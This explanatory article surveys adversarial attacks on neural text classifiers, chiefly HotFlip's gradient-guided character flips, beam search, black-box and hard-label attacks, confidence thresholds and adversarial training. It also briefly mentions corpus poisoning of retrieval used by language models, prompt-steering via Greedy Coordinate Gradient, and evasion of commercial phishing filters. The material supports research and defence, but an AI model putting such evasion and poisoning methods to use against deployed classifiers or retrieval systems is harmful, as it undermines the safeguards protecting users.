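# Black-box and white-box attacks on text classifiers: success rates under confidence thresholds

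## What can the attacker see, and what counts as a successful attack?

A text classifier is a program that assigns text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as spam and not spam, positive and negative reviews, or several news topics. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples. A small edit to the input, sometimes a single character, can change their answer. Researchers call an input edited for this purpose an adversarial example. The idea is older than today's networks. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, lists work from 2004 on simple linear spam filters among the early cases in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning.

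Published success rates for attacks on text classifiers range from a few per cent of inputs to nearly all of them. Much of this variation comes from differences in what the attacker could observe about the model and what the experimenters counted as a success.

### From raw scores to a confidence

The network computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class. Logits can take any value. The softmax function then turns them into probabilities by raising e (about 2.72) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Only the differences between logits affect these probabilities. The classifier predicts the class with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence. Usage of the term varies, and *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses "confidence score" for both the logit and the softmax output.

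AG's News is a standard test dataset of news items in four equally sized classes: World, Sports, Business, and Science/Technology. One item reports the hundredth birthday of the South African township of Soweto, celebrated "in a mood of optimism". *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) attacked a classifier that labeled this sentence World with 57% confidence. The paper gives only that percentage; the logits below are invented to reproduce it.

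| Class | Logit | e to the power of the logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 2.0 | 7.39 | 57% |
| Sports | 0.1 | 1.11 | 9% |
| Business | 0.5 | 1.65 | 13% |
| Science/Technology | 1.0 | 2.72 | 21% |

When Ebrahimi and colleagues changed "mood" to "mooP", the same classifier labeled the sentence Science/Technology with 95% confidence. A model is not necessarily right 95% of the time when its confidence is 95%. Calibration describes how closely confidence matches accuracy.

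### The true label has to survive the edit

An edit makes an adversarial example only if it changes the classifier's prediction while leaving the correct label the same, so that the new prediction is an error. Changing "this was a good movie" to "this was a bad movie" doesn't meet this requirement, because the correct label changes too, and a classifier that switches from positive to negative is right.

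Researchers can require that changes to an image be too small for the eye to notice, but a reader can see any changed character in a text. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, therefore define success by a goal and a list of constraints. The attack starts from an input that the model classifies correctly, reaches its goal (usually any wrong class), and respects limits on changes of meaning, grammar errors, the number of characters changed, or how suspicious the text looks. Success rates depend heavily on how strictly experimenters enforce these limits. When Morris and colleagues tightened the limits on meaning and grammar for TextFooler, a well-known attack that swaps words for synonyms, its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%.

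Human readers can test whether an altered text keeps its original label. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, showed 378 people movie and service reviews, some original and some altered by nine word-swapping attacks. The participants correctly labelled 71.86% of the altered texts and 88.78% of the originals, so the attacks account for about 17 points of the 28% error rate on altered texts. Accuracy varied widely between attacks. It was 55.4%, little better than chance, on texts from BAE and CLARE, and 85.9% on texts from TextFooler.

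Character edits do better by this standard. Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed a character change only if the result was not already in the vocabulary, so an edit could not turn one real word into another. They then had crowd workers classify 600 news items, half of them altered. Median accuracy fell from 87.49% on the unaltered items to 85.71% on the altered ones. But Dyrmishi and colleagues point out that readers spot misspellings easily and that a spelling checker can often reverse them.

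### Four levels of access

**Parameters and gradients.** A white-box attacker knows the model's parameters and can run the model privately. The decisive advantage is access to gradients. Training uses them to adjust the network and reduce the loss, a number that is high when the true class gets a low probability. An attacker can instead compute the gradient with respect to the input, which estimates how much each possible character change would raise the loss, for all changes at once. Few outsiders have this access to a commercial system. According to NIST, the main reason to study white-box attacks is that they test a system against the worst case.

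A score-based black-box attacker can only send inputs and read the probability of each class. The attacker has to query the model to learn an edit's effect, but the query measures that effect exactly. TextFooler deletes each word in turn, records how far the true class's probability drops, and then replaces words, starting with those that caused the largest drops. The attacker tries to reduce the margin, which is the true class's probability minus that of its strongest rival. In the Soweto example, the margin is 57 minus 21, or 36 points. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026), a paper on blocking such attacks, counts an attack as successful once the margin turns negative.

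Labels in the literature are not always reliable at this level, so what the attacker reads from the model is a better guide. *destroR* (Ahmed, Shareen and colleagues, 2025), a study of classifiers for Bangla, calls one of its attacks "gray-box" because it queries the model to rank words by importance. It calls TextFooler black-box, although TextFooler does much the same.

A **hard-label** black-box attacker sees only the predicted class. Most edits leave the label unchanged, so most queries don't show whether the attack is getting closer. Attackers get around this by swapping random words for synonyms until the label changes, however damaged the text, and then working back towards the original while keeping the error. *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) follows this procedure and also counts how often a change at each position coincided with a wrong label, as a rough substitute for the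 missing scores. Guo and colleagues regard the hard-label setting as the practical one, since most commercial services return no confidence scores. Hard-label attacks are generally weaker than score-based ones, according to *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026). A hard-label attacker also cannot tell an error at 40% confidence from an error at 99%, which matters for everything below.

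In a transfer attack, the attacker builds the adversarial text on a substitute model and then uses it on the target. The attacker can compute anything on the substitute, including gradients, but nothing on the target, so success depends on the two models making similar mistakes. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SEP-Attack*, combine several substitutes, search for texts that lower the weighted margin across all of them, and submit a small set of the most promising candidates. They count a success if any candidate fools the target, which is a looser standard than allowing one try. They also note that gradients transfer poorly between text models because different models split text into different units, so a change computed for one may not exist for another. Transfer attacks can still work outside the laboratory. NIST reports that researchers evaded the email protection of the security company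 Proofpoint by training a shadow model and using what they learned from it.

### Random and keyboard-neighbour flips

The simplest edits need no information about the model. A flip replaces one character with another, and a random flip picks both the position and the new character at random. *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* (Belinkov and Bisk, 2017) defines a type of noise closer to human typing, called Key. It replaces one letter in each word with a neighboring letter on the keyboard, so that "noise" becomes "noide". Belinkov and Bisk used it to test how translation systems cope with typos, and they applied it without looking at any system's output.

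Ebrahimi and colleagues adapted Key for classifiers and loosened it. Key replaces a letter with one of its few neighbours on the keyboard, while their variant, Key\*, picks at random from the other 25 letters of the alphabet. Key\* can therefore make any flip that Key can, as well as many others. For example, Key could not have produced the "mooP" that changed the Soweto story's label to Science/Technology, because P is not near D on the keyboard, but Key\* could have by chance.

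The Key\* attacker in the experiment sends randomly changed texts to the classifier and searches greedily, keeping the best edit found at each step. Ranking edits requires some kind of score, so this is a score-based attack, though a crude one. Any comparison with gradient-guided edits should account for the fact that this attacker proposes edits at random but selects them by score.

### Success rates and the two budgets

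The attack success rate is the share of inputs the model originally classified correctly that the attack causes it to misclassify. Leaving out inputs the model already gets wrong avoids counting its ordinary mistakes as successful attacks. Ahmed and colleagues' program marks these inputs as mispredictions and skips them.

Suppose a classifier gets 920 of 1,000 articles right and an attack turns 690 of those into errors. The attack success rate is 690 out of 920, or 75%. Counting every wrong answer after the attack gives 77% instead, because it includes the 80 articles the classifier already got wrong. Some papers report the accuracy after the attack, which is 23% here (230 of 1,000 articles). All three figures describe the same result, so a 75% in one paper and a 77% in another may not reflect any difference between the attacks.

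A success rate means little without the attack's budgets. The edit budget is the largest number or share of characters or words the attacker may change. Ebrahimi and colleagues let the attacker change up to 10% of the characters. The Soweto sentence has 98 characters, counting spaces, so this budget would allow nine flips, though one was enough. Ahmed and colleagues cap their word-swapping attack at 20% of the tokens, the units the model divides the text into.

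The query budget is the largest number of inputs the attacker may send to the model. It hardly constrains a white-box attacker, who has a copy of the model. For other attackers, queries cost money, and sending many near-identical texts makes detection more likely. Trying every single-letter flip of the Soweto sentence would take roughly 2,500 queries. For AG's News, Guo and colleagues set limits of 100, 200 and 300 queries per article, after finding that TextFooler needs 255 on average. They count every query, including those used to find a first wrong answer.

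Tests against BERT, a widely used language model, show that an attacker who can change more words needs fewer queries and less information about the model. TextFooler's success rate on AG's News was 16% with 100 queries, 36% with 200 and 56% with 300. The hard-label attacks, which have less information and usually do worse, reached 78% with only 100 queries, but they changed between 14% and 39% of the words in their successful texts. With the same number of queries, TextFooler changed about 6% of the words in its successful texts.

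### Success at a threshold

All the rates so far count any change of the predicted class to a wrong one, whatever the model's confidence. Under a stricter test, an attack succeeds only if the model misclassifies the text and gives the wrong class a probability of at least τ (tau), the confidence threshold. Ebrahimi and colleagues report their main results this way, plotting the success rate against τ. The Soweto flip, where the model gave the wrong class a probability of 95%, succeeds at τ = 0.9 but would fail at τ = 0.96.

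The effect of a confidence threshold depends on the number of classes. With two classes, the predicted class always has a probability of at least 50%, so τ = 0.5 excludes nothing. With four, the predicted class can have little more than 25%. For example, logits of 1.1, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.0 give it 27%. A threshold of 0.5 is then stricter than requiring only a wrong prediction. If the Science/Technology logit in the table rises from 1.0 to 2.1 and the others stay the same, the prediction becomes wrong, but its confidence is only 45%, so the attack fails at τ = 0.5.

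Real attacks can change a label without making the model confident in the wrong one. In an example from Ahmed and colleagues, a three-class sentiment model rated a Bangla comment positive with 53% confidence. Replacing one word changed the rating to neutral with 47% confidence, which is a misclassification but would not pass a 50% threshold. Their study also counts a large drop in confidence as a partial success, even when the label stays the same. Neither outcome is much use to an attacker who needs a confident wrong answer.

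Some attackers need the classifier to be confident in its wrong answer, because operators often let a system act alone only when its output is confident and send the rest to a person. NIST describes a commercial phishing detector that classifies images of web pages and sends uncertain cases to security analysts. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 of these uncertain cases, so those attacks had lowered the detector's confidence but had not avoided human review.

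## How does a gradient pick which character to change?

A white-box attacker can use the gradient to estimate the effect of every possible character change at once. HotFlip (Ebrahimi et al., ACL 2018) treats each change as a direction in which the input can move and computes how steeply the loss rises in that direction.

### Characters as vectors

A derivative describes the effect of a small, gradual change, but letters don't change gradually. HotFlip gets around this by writing each character as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry for every character in the alphabet. The entry for the character present is 1 and the others are 0. In an alphabet of just a, b and c, the letter b is (0, 1, 0).

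The network converts each one-hot vector into an embedding, a list of numbers that it learned during training. The news classifier in the HotFlip experiments used 25 numbers per character. Programs normally look up the embedding in a table, but multiplying the one-hot vector by the table gives the same result and, unlike a look-up, has a derivative. In his doctoral thesis, *Robustness of Neural Networks for Discrete Input*, Ebrahimi (2018) uses this multiplication to carry the gradient back through the embedding to the one-hot vector.

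The attacker gets a derivative for every character of the alphabet at every position, including characters that don't appear there. An absent character has an entry of 0, and its derivative is the rate at which the loss would rise if that entry increased slightly. The network can compute with a fractional entry, such as 0.01 for P, even though no real text would produce one.

### Scoring a flip

A classifier's loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gives the true class. The classifier originally gave the Soweto sentence a 57% probability of being World, the correct class, so the loss was 0.56. Changing "mood" to "mooP" raised Science/Technology to 95%, leaving at most 5% for World and a loss of at least 3.0. Most flips raise the loss far less. In an example from Ebrahimi's thesis, changing "township" to "townshiq" in the same sentence left World at 52%, a loss of 0.65.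 The attacker wants to find the flips that raise the loss most without trying every flip.

Replacing character a with character b changes two entries of the one-hot vector. The entry for a falls from 1 to 0 and the entry for b rises from 0 to 1. The flip is therefore a vector with −1 in a's place, +1 in b's place and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying each derivative by the change in its entry and adding up the results gives

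estimated rise in loss = (derivative for b) − (derivative for a)

or, in the notation of the paper, ∂J/∂x⁽ᵇ⁾ − ∂J/∂x⁽ᵃ⁾, where J is the loss. Mathematicians call this a first-order estimate. It assumes that the loss keeps rising at its initial rate all the way from a to b. The attacker computes the difference for every position and every replacement character, and makes the flip with the largest.

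The example below uses invented derivatives for the last two letters of "mood" and three candidate replacements.

| Position | Derivative for the current letter | Derivative for P | Derivative for q | Derivative for x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| third letter, "o" | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| fourth letter, "d" | −0.4 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Subtracting the current letter's derivative from each candidate's gives six estimates:

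| Position | Flip to P | Flip to q | Flip to x |
|---|---|---|---|
| third letter, "o" | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| fourth letter, "d" | **1.2** | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The attacker replaces "d" with "P" because this removes a character that was lowering the loss and adds one that raises it. The largest single derivative in the first table, 0.9, belongs to a "P" in the third position, but putting it there would remove an "o" that was already raising the loss.

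All these derivatives come from one forward pass, which runs the text through the network and computes the loss, and one backward pass, which works back from the loss to the input. The attacker then only has to subtract derivatives and sort the differences. A text of 200 characters and an alphabet of 70 give 14,000 differences, which a computer can easily sort.

The procedure raises the loss on the true class without targeting a particular wrong class. An attacker who wants a specific wrong class can instead compute the derivatives of the loss for that class and look for the flip that most reduces that loss.

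### Insertions and deletions

HotFlip can also insert and delete characters by treating each operation as a chain of flips. The network represents each word as a fixed number of slots and fills the unused slots at the end with a padding symbol. Inserting an exclamation mark to turn "past" into "pas!t" changes the fourth slot from "t" to "!" and the fifth from padding to "t". Deleting the "o" from "actor" changes the fourth slot from "o" to "r" and the fifth from "r" to padding. HotFlip estimates the rise in loss by summing the differences for all the slots that change. Ebrahimi and his co-authors later added swaps of two neighbouring letters, which are treated as two flips.

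Inserting or deleting a letter near the start of a long word shifts many letters. Deleting the "l" from "lowered" changes seven slots, so its estimate is the sum of seven differences and can be large just because there are so many. To compare operations fairly, Ebrahimi and colleagues divide each estimate by the length of its vector. The vector for a chain of N flips has 2N nonzero entries, each −1 or +1, so its length is √(2N). Suppose the estimate is 2.1 for the deletion in "lowered" and 1.2 for the flip in "mood". Dividing by √14 and √2 gives 0.56 and 0.85, so the flip now ranks first.

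Ebrahimi reports in the thesis that normalising the vectors had little impact. Flips were the most common choice against the news classifier. On news texts of up to 25 words, the attacker needed an average of 3.64 edits with flips, 3.95 with insertions and 4.69 with deletions. A likely reason is that a flip lets the attacker choose both the position and the new letter, while a deletion lets the attacker choose only the position, and the word's spelling determines the rest.

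### Several edits

One flip is often not enough. The derivatives describe the text before the edit, so they go out of date once a letter changes. In a greedy search, the attacker makes the best flip, runs new forward and backward passes on the edited text, and repeats. The search stops when the classifier gives a wrong answer or the edit budget runs out.

Greedy search can miss the best sequence of flips because it chooses each flip without considering the next. Suppose flip A has an estimate of 1.2 and flip B has 1.0. The best flip to follow A adds 0.3, while the best to follow B adds 0.9. Greedy search takes A and reaches 1.5, but starting with B would have reached 1.9.

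Beam search reduces this risk by keeping several partly edited texts at each step. The number it keeps is the beam width, b. The attacker computes new gradients for each text, ranks every way of adding one edit to any of them, and keeps the best b results. With a width of 2, the search in the example would have kept both A and B and found the better pair. Greedy search is beam search with a width of 1. Ebrahimi and colleagues used a width of 10 for classification and allowed only one change per word to speed up the search.

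Wider beams have diminishing returns, at least in word-swapping attacks. In *Searching for a Search Method*, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) compared search methods under the same permitted edits, scoring candidates by querying the model instead of using gradients. In one test on BERT with Yelp reviews, greedy search succeeded on 39.5% of texts with an average of 810 queries, while a beam of 8 succeeded on 42.7% with 5,546 queries. For HotFlip, the benefit of a beam depends on how much confidence the model must have in the wrong answer, as the next section describes.

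To rank partly edited texts, HotFlip scores each sequence of edits by adding up the estimates made at each step. An alternative score adds the estimate for the next edit to the true loss of the text so far, which the forward pass has already computed, so only the latest step is estimated. The two scores gave almost identical success rates on the news classifier. *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation* (Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou, 2018) extended HotFlip to translation systems, where the score using the true loss worked better.

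An attacker can also work faster by computing the gradients once and making all the highest-ranked flips together. Ebrahimi and colleagues used this method to produce altered texts quickly for training more robust models. It is a weaker attack than beam search because it doesn't account for how one flip changes the value of another.

### What the gradient saves

Trying every combination of edits is infeasible. A text of 200 characters with an alphabet of 70 allows about 97 million combinations of two flips and about 10⁶⁴ combinations of 20. A realistic attacker without gradients therefore also has to use beam search, but with exact scores. At each step, the attacker sends the model every possible one-character change to every text in the beam and reads the resulting loss.

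That exact search takes on the order of brL|V| queries, where b is the beam width, r the number of edits, L the length of the text and |V| the size of the alphabet. Making 20 edits to a 200-character text, with a beam width of 10 and an alphabet of 70, takes about 10 × 20 × 200 × 70, or 2.8 million queries. The gradient version needs one forward and one backward pass per text in the beam at each step, so it takes on the order of br passes of each kind, or about 200 in this example.

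In the second formula, the number of passes doesn't depend on the length of the text or the size of the alphabet, though longer texts still take longer to process. This matters even more for attacks that replace whole words or tokens, which choose from a vocabulary of many thousands. Scoring a single position exactly would take one forward pass for every token in the vocabulary, so *CamoDocs* (2026), a paper on planting misleading documents in the collections that language models search, still uses HotFlip's estimate.

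Ebrahimi and colleagues timed the two kinds of search on 100 texts averaging 44 characters, with an alphabet of 80 characters. They gave the gradient search a beam of 10 and the exact search a beam of 5, because the gradient search is less thorough. Both searches eventually fooled the classifier on all 100 texts.

| Changes needed | Exact search: share of texts | Exact search: time | Gradient search: share of texts | Gradient search: time |
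|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 10.3 s | 34% | 0.11 s |
| 2 | 29% | 70.2 s | 29% | 0.93 s |
| 3 or more | 12% | 705 s | 37% | 2.7 s |

According to Ebrahimi and colleagues' poster for the paper, the gradient search needs one more flip on average but runs much faster. Ebrahimi's thesis reports an average speed-up of 90 times. Cutting the gradient beam to 5 raised the speed-up to 400 times, but the search then failed on a few of the texts.

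The 90-fold difference in running time is much smaller than the difference in query counts. For the first flip, the exact search has to score about 3,500 candidates (44 × 80), while the gradient search needs one forward and one backward pass. The time difference is probably smaller because a computer can process many candidate texts in parallel, so 3,500 queries take far less than 3,500 times as long as one. An attacker who pays a commercial service for each query would still have to pay for all 3,500.

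Even with gradients, an attack can be slow. *White-to-Black* (2019) points out that HotFlip carries nothing over from one text to the next, so the attacker has to run the full search again each time. Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025), in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, used the method to write passages that a search engine would rank highly for many different queries. Each 50-token passage took an average of four hours on one graphics processor, mostly because the program computed gradients separately for every query paired with the passage. Averaging the queries beforehand cut the time to 15 minutes.

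### Why the estimate can be wrong

The estimate would be exact if the loss were a linear function of the one-hot entries. But neural networks are nonlinear, and a flip moves an entry all the way from 0 to 1, so the slope at the start may be a poor predictor of the loss at the end.

The classifier builds a representation of each word from its characters, and changing one letter can alter that representation substantially. Ebrahimi and colleagues looked up which ordinary words had the most similar representations after an edit. When they changed "local" to "loral", the closest words were "moral" and "coral". When they changed "talk" to "taln", the closest words included "tall", "tale" and "talent". The original word was not among the nearest few in either case. A gradient computed at "talk" therefore only roughly predicts how the classifier will respond to "taln", which it represents much as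 it does "talent".

In the translation study, Ebrahimi and colleagues measured the error in the gradient's estimates. They took each sentence in a German test set and, in every word, made the flip with the highest estimated rise in loss. They then compared the sum of the estimates for each sentence with the true rise in loss. The estimates varied less from sentence to sentence than the true rises did. The rank correlation between them was 0.61, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The researchers concluded that the estimate is good enough for ranking edits.

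That evidence is weaker than it looks because the test compared whole sentences, while an attacker has to rank different flips within one text. Longer sentences contain more flips, which tends to raise both totals, so some of the correlation may reflect sentence length. The test also covered only the flips that the gradient ranked highest in each word, so it could not detect good flips that the gradient ranked low.

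In the timing experiment, the exact search fooled the classifier with a single flip on 59% of the texts, and the gradient search did so on 34%. So for at least a quarter of the texts, one flip was enough but the gradient search didn't find it. In the "mood" example, this would happen if changing "o" to "q" raised the loss by 2.5 despite an estimate of only 0.2, while the top-ranked change, from "d" to "P", raised it by 0.9. The attacker would make the weaker flip and then need another.

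Many later attacks deal with this by using the gradient only to draw up a shortlist. In the experiments of Li and colleagues, the program picks a position at random, uses the gradient to select the 100 most promising tokens, and runs the model on each to find the best. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a 2023 method for finding prompts that steer a language model, works in a similar way. *ADAPT* (2026) assumes that the gradient predicts the effect of replacing one token with another, then tests a sample of the top-ranked tokens with forward passes. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) still uses the simpler method of repeatedly making the replacement with the highest estimate, much as HotFlip's greedy search does.

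Shortlisting corrects the order of the candidates on the list, but the attack never tests a strong edit that the gradient ranks 500th.

### Cheaper, but not better informed

This procedure doesn't give the attacker any edits that are unavailable without gradients. The exact search correctly scores every flip that the gradient ranks, using only the probability of the true class, which a score-based black-box attacker can read. With enough queries, that attacker can always find a single flip at least as good as the one chosen by the gradient.

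Over several edits, the comparison is less strict because neither search is exhaustive. A gradient search might keep a sequence of edits that an exact search with a narrow beam would drop, but only by luck or because its beam is wider, since the gradient contains no better information about where the sequence leads.

Yoo and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they used gradients only to decide which words to replace first. In one test on Yelp reviews, ranking words by the size of their gradient gave a success rate of 33.2% with an average of 55 queries. Masking each word in turn and measuring the change in the score gave the same success rate but took 187 queries. With a different source of replacement words, the gradient ranking again needed fewer queries, 189 against 344, but its success rate was 77.6% against 92.3%. Replacing words in random order succeeded 72.3% of the time, so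 the gradient added little in that test.

How much the saved queries matter depends on how many the attacker is allowed. Scoring every possible first flip in the Soweto sentence takes nearly 7,000 queries if the alphabet has 70 characters instead of 26 letters. A black-box attacker limited to 300 queries per article, the highest limit Guo and colleagues set in their tests, could check only about one flip in 23. A white-box attacker could rank them all after one forward and one backward pass.

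## What did the HotFlip experiment find as the confidence threshold rose?

Searching for damaging edits takes much less computation with gradients. In 2018, Ebrahimi and colleagues tested how well a gradient-based search works when the classifier must also be confident in its wrong answer. They attacked one news classifier in three ways and plotted each attack's success rate against confidence thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9.

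### The classifier and the attackers

The classifier learned from 120,000 AG's News articles, and another 7,600 were available for testing. It uses a 2016 design called a CharCNN-LSTM. In this design, 1,000 filters, each six characters wide, slide along every word and turn its spelling into a vector. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) then reads these vectors in order, carrying information forward from word to word, and a softmax after the last word gives the four probabilities. The model misclassified 8.27% of the test articles.

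For the threshold experiment, the researchers attacked 760 articles, or 10% of the test set. As before, they changed at most 10% of the characters and made no edit that produced a known word.

Two of the attackers were white-box and used HotFlip's gradient estimates, one with a beam search of width 10 and the other with a greedy search. The third was the black-box Key\* attacker, which made random flips and also searched greedily.

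### The results

Beam search fooled the classifier on more than 90% of the articles even at a threshold of 0.9. Greedy search did worse, especially at high thresholds, and Key\* did worst. Ebrahimi and colleagues published the other results only as curves, without exact rates for greedy search or Key\*.

An attack that succeeds at a confidence threshold of 0.9 also succeeds at every lower threshold, so beam search's success rate must have stayed above 90% throughout. The text gives a figure only for 0.9, so it is unclear how far the rate fell between 0.5 and 0.9.

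The attacker needed more edits to reach the higher threshold. In his thesis, Ebrahimi reports that it changed an average of 4.1% of the characters at a threshold of 0.5 and 5.28% at 0.9. (The paper gives 4.18% for the lower threshold.) In a 200-character article, that is about eight characters at 0.5 and between ten and eleven at 0.9, out of a budget of 20.

According to the thesis, only 30% of the successful texts had one or two changes, so the paper's opening examples, with one changed character each, make the attack look less intrusive than it usually was. One is the Soweto story. In the other, changing "opposition" to "oBposition" shifts the classifier's prediction for a story about British politics from 75% World to 94% Business. In a more typical example, a technology story of about 170 characters has five altered words, including "open-sourhe", "Linui" and "technolowy".

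The 90% figure is fairly reliable for this classifier. With 760 articles, the margin of error from sampling is about two percentage points. Ebrahimi and colleagues don't state whether they counted articles that the model had misclassified before the attack. If they counted all of those as successes, the success rate on articles that the model originally classified correctly would be 89%.

### Was it the gradients or the search?

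The beam-search attacker had access to the model's parameters and also searched more thoroughly than Key\*, so the gap between them can't be credited to gradients alone. Comparing greedy search with Key\* is fairer, since both attackers kept a single text at each step.

Even those two attackers differed in the edits they could make, as well as in their access to the model. HotFlip can insert, delete and replace characters, while Key\* can only replace them. About 80% of HotFlip's edits were replacements, or flips, and most of the others were deletions. Key\* therefore lacked some of the edits that HotFlip used, although flips alone are enough to fool this classifier on most articles.

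A bigger problem is that Ebrahimi and colleagues don't state how many random edits Key\* tried before choosing one. Suppose one in 100 possible flips would change the classifier's answer. An attacker trying random flips would have a 1% chance of finding one in a single try, about 10% in 10 tries, 63% in 100, and 95% in 300. The gradient attacker ranks every possible flip at once. Without knowing the number of tries, we can't tell whether Key\* did badly because it lacked gradients or because it sent too few queries.

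Ebrahimi's thesis separates the effect of beam search from that of the gradients guiding it by replacing the gradients with random numbers. At a confidence threshold of 0.5, beam search succeeded on over 90% of articles with real gradients but only 6.2% with random numbers. Making the same number of changes as HotFlip at random, without beam search, succeeded on 2.7%. Keeping several candidates therefore achieves little if the attacker can't tell which are promising.

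This is strong evidence that the attacker needs some information about which edits will work. A score-based black-box attacker can get that information from queries, so it doesn't have to come from gradients.

### Could people still classify the altered articles?

In the human check described earlier, participants' median accuracy was less than two points lower on altered articles than on unaltered ones. The classifier had classified all 600 articles in the study correctly before the attack, but it misclassified the 300 that were altered.

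The effect was somewhat larger than the median suggests. At least three crowd workers labelled each article. In an earlier version of the paper, Ebrahimi and colleagues report that at least one worker chose the correct class for 98.3% of the unaltered articles and 98% of the altered ones. But the share of articles that all three workers labelled correctly was 7.95 points lower for the altered articles. Some edits apparently made an article harder to classify but not unrecognisable.

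Ebrahimi attributes most of the workers' errors to articles that were already ambiguous before the edits. On each of four altered articles, every worker chose the same wrong class. The workers labelled one of these, about a trade dispute between the European Union and the United States, as World, but its label in the dataset is Business. The edits clearly hid something important in only one of the four, a story about odd items for sale on eBay in which "PC museum" became "P\museul".

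The study doesn't show whether texts that meet the 0.9 threshold are equally readable, because Ebrahimi and colleagues describe the altered articles only as misclassified and give no minimum confidence. Readers might find those texts harder to read, since the attacker makes about 29% more changes on average at 0.9 than at 0.5.

### Training the classifier to resist

Ebrahimi and colleagues also tested whether adversarial training could make a classifier resist the attack. This method trains the classifier on attacked texts with their correct labels. They changed 20% of the characters in each training text using the quick version of HotFlip, which makes all its flips at once.

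The HotFlip experiment compared this method with two alternatives. One added Key\* examples to the training data instead. The other left the text unchanged and used gradients to add harmful noise to the character embeddings.

The researchers then attacked each model on the full test set with HotFlip's beam search, using only flips. They set no confidence threshold, so any wrong class counted as a success.

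| Training | Error on unaltered articles | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 8.27% | 98.16% |
| Key\* examples | 8.60% | 95.63% |
| Noise on the embeddings | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| HotFlip examples | 7.65% | 69.32% |

The 98.16% in this table and the 90% at a threshold of 0.9 come from tests that allowed different edits and used different numbers of articles, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much requiring high confidence lowers the success rate.

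Training on Key\* examples lowered the attack success rate by only 2.5 points, while training on HotFlip examples lowered it by almost 29. This is probably because random flips seldom expose the weaknesses that a gradient search finds, so the model is rarely trained on them. Even dropout, a standard training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network, did better than Key\* examples. In the earlier version of the paper, Ebrahimi and colleagues report an attack success rate of 93.59% with dropout and an error of 7.81% on unaltered articles.

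The test favoured HotFlip training, because the attacker at test time used the same gradient method and the same kind of edit. Even after HotFlip training, the attack succeeded on more than two-thirds of articles. The researchers attribute this mainly to the test using a stronger beam search than the quick attack used in training. They did not report how well any of the models resisted Key\*.

The differences in accuracy on the 7,600 unaltered articles are small. HotFlip training avoided about 47 errors, and Key\* training added about 25. With one figure for each method and no repeated runs, the increase from Key\* training could easily be due to chance.

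### Later tests

No one seems to have published a rerun of the threshold curve. The closest test is in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019), which also used AG's News and HotFlip but attacked a simpler convolutional network. The attacker could make at most two changes, each replacing a character with a neighbour on the keyboard. That limit is far tighter than 10% of the characters, so success rates should be much lower.

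With so few permitted edits, the researchers could also try every combination, up to about 260,000 for a single article. This showed how many articles the best possible attack would break. They reported accuracy before and after each attack, which converts to the following approximate success rates:

| Training | HotFlip success rate | Exhaustive search success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 16% | 27% |
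| Random keyboard typos | 12% | 19% |
| HotFlip examples | 6% | 10% |

HotFlip examples again gave more protection than random ones, and this time the result also held against an attacker that didn't use gradients. This supports the ranking in the 2018 table, although the random examples here were limited to keyboard neighbours.

The exhaustive search also showed that, on the ordinarily trained model, HotFlip broke only about 58% of the articles that some pair of typos would have broken. The gap was much larger in the same paper's test on sentences from film reviews, which allowed up to three typos. After training on HotFlip examples, the model still classified 74.9% of the sentences correctly under a HotFlip attack, but it classified only 25.8% correctly under every permitted combination of typos. A low HotFlip success rate can therefore make a model seem safer than it is, and the 69.32%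 in the 2018 experiment is best read as a minimum for what a stronger attacker could achieve with the same edits.

Newer attacks can come much closer to the best possible result. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) tested Charmer, a character-level attack from 2024, on AG's News classifiers trained to make their robustness easier to prove. The most accurate of these classified 74.80% of unaltered articles correctly. When Charmer could insert, delete or replace one character, accuracy fell to 62.20%. Trying every possible one-character edit lowered it only to 62.07%. With two edits, Charmer lowered accuracy to 46.47%.

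Neither of these papers required a minimum confidence in the wrong answer, and neither did *White-to-Black*. It used a modified HotFlip against a classifier of toxic comments and stopped as soon as the toxicity score fell below 0.5, which is where the predicted label changes when there are only two classes.

The finding that beam search exceeds 90% success at a threshold of 0.9 comes from one classifier and one dataset. The 2018 paper also tested a classifier that judged the sentiment of film reviews, but in that test Ebrahimi and colleagues changed whole words and set no threshold. They allowed only replacements with a similar meaning and the same part of speech. Under those limits, one or two replacements fooled the model on 41 sentences, or 2% of those it had classified correctly. When the attacker could replace any one word with a string the model didn't recognise, the success rate rose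 to 22.1%, according to the earlier version. HotFlip's high success rate on news articles therefore depended heavily on the freedom to misspell words.

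## How do random and keyboard-neighbour edits compare with gradient-guided ones?

The Key\* attacker did worst in the HotFlip experiment, but what we can conclude from this about random flips depends on how many it tried. A text of 200 characters, with an alphabet of 70, has 200 × 69 = 13,800 possible single flips. Suppose 0.2% of them, or about 28, change the classifier's answer. A single random flip then fails 99.8% of the time. If the attacker makes 100 tries, each on a fresh copy of the text, the chance that all of them fail is 0.998 to the power of 100, or 82%, so it finds a successful flip 18% of the time. With 1,000 tries, this rises to 86%.

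Some texts have fewer weak points. If only one of the 13,800 flips works, 1,000 random tries find it 7% of the time.

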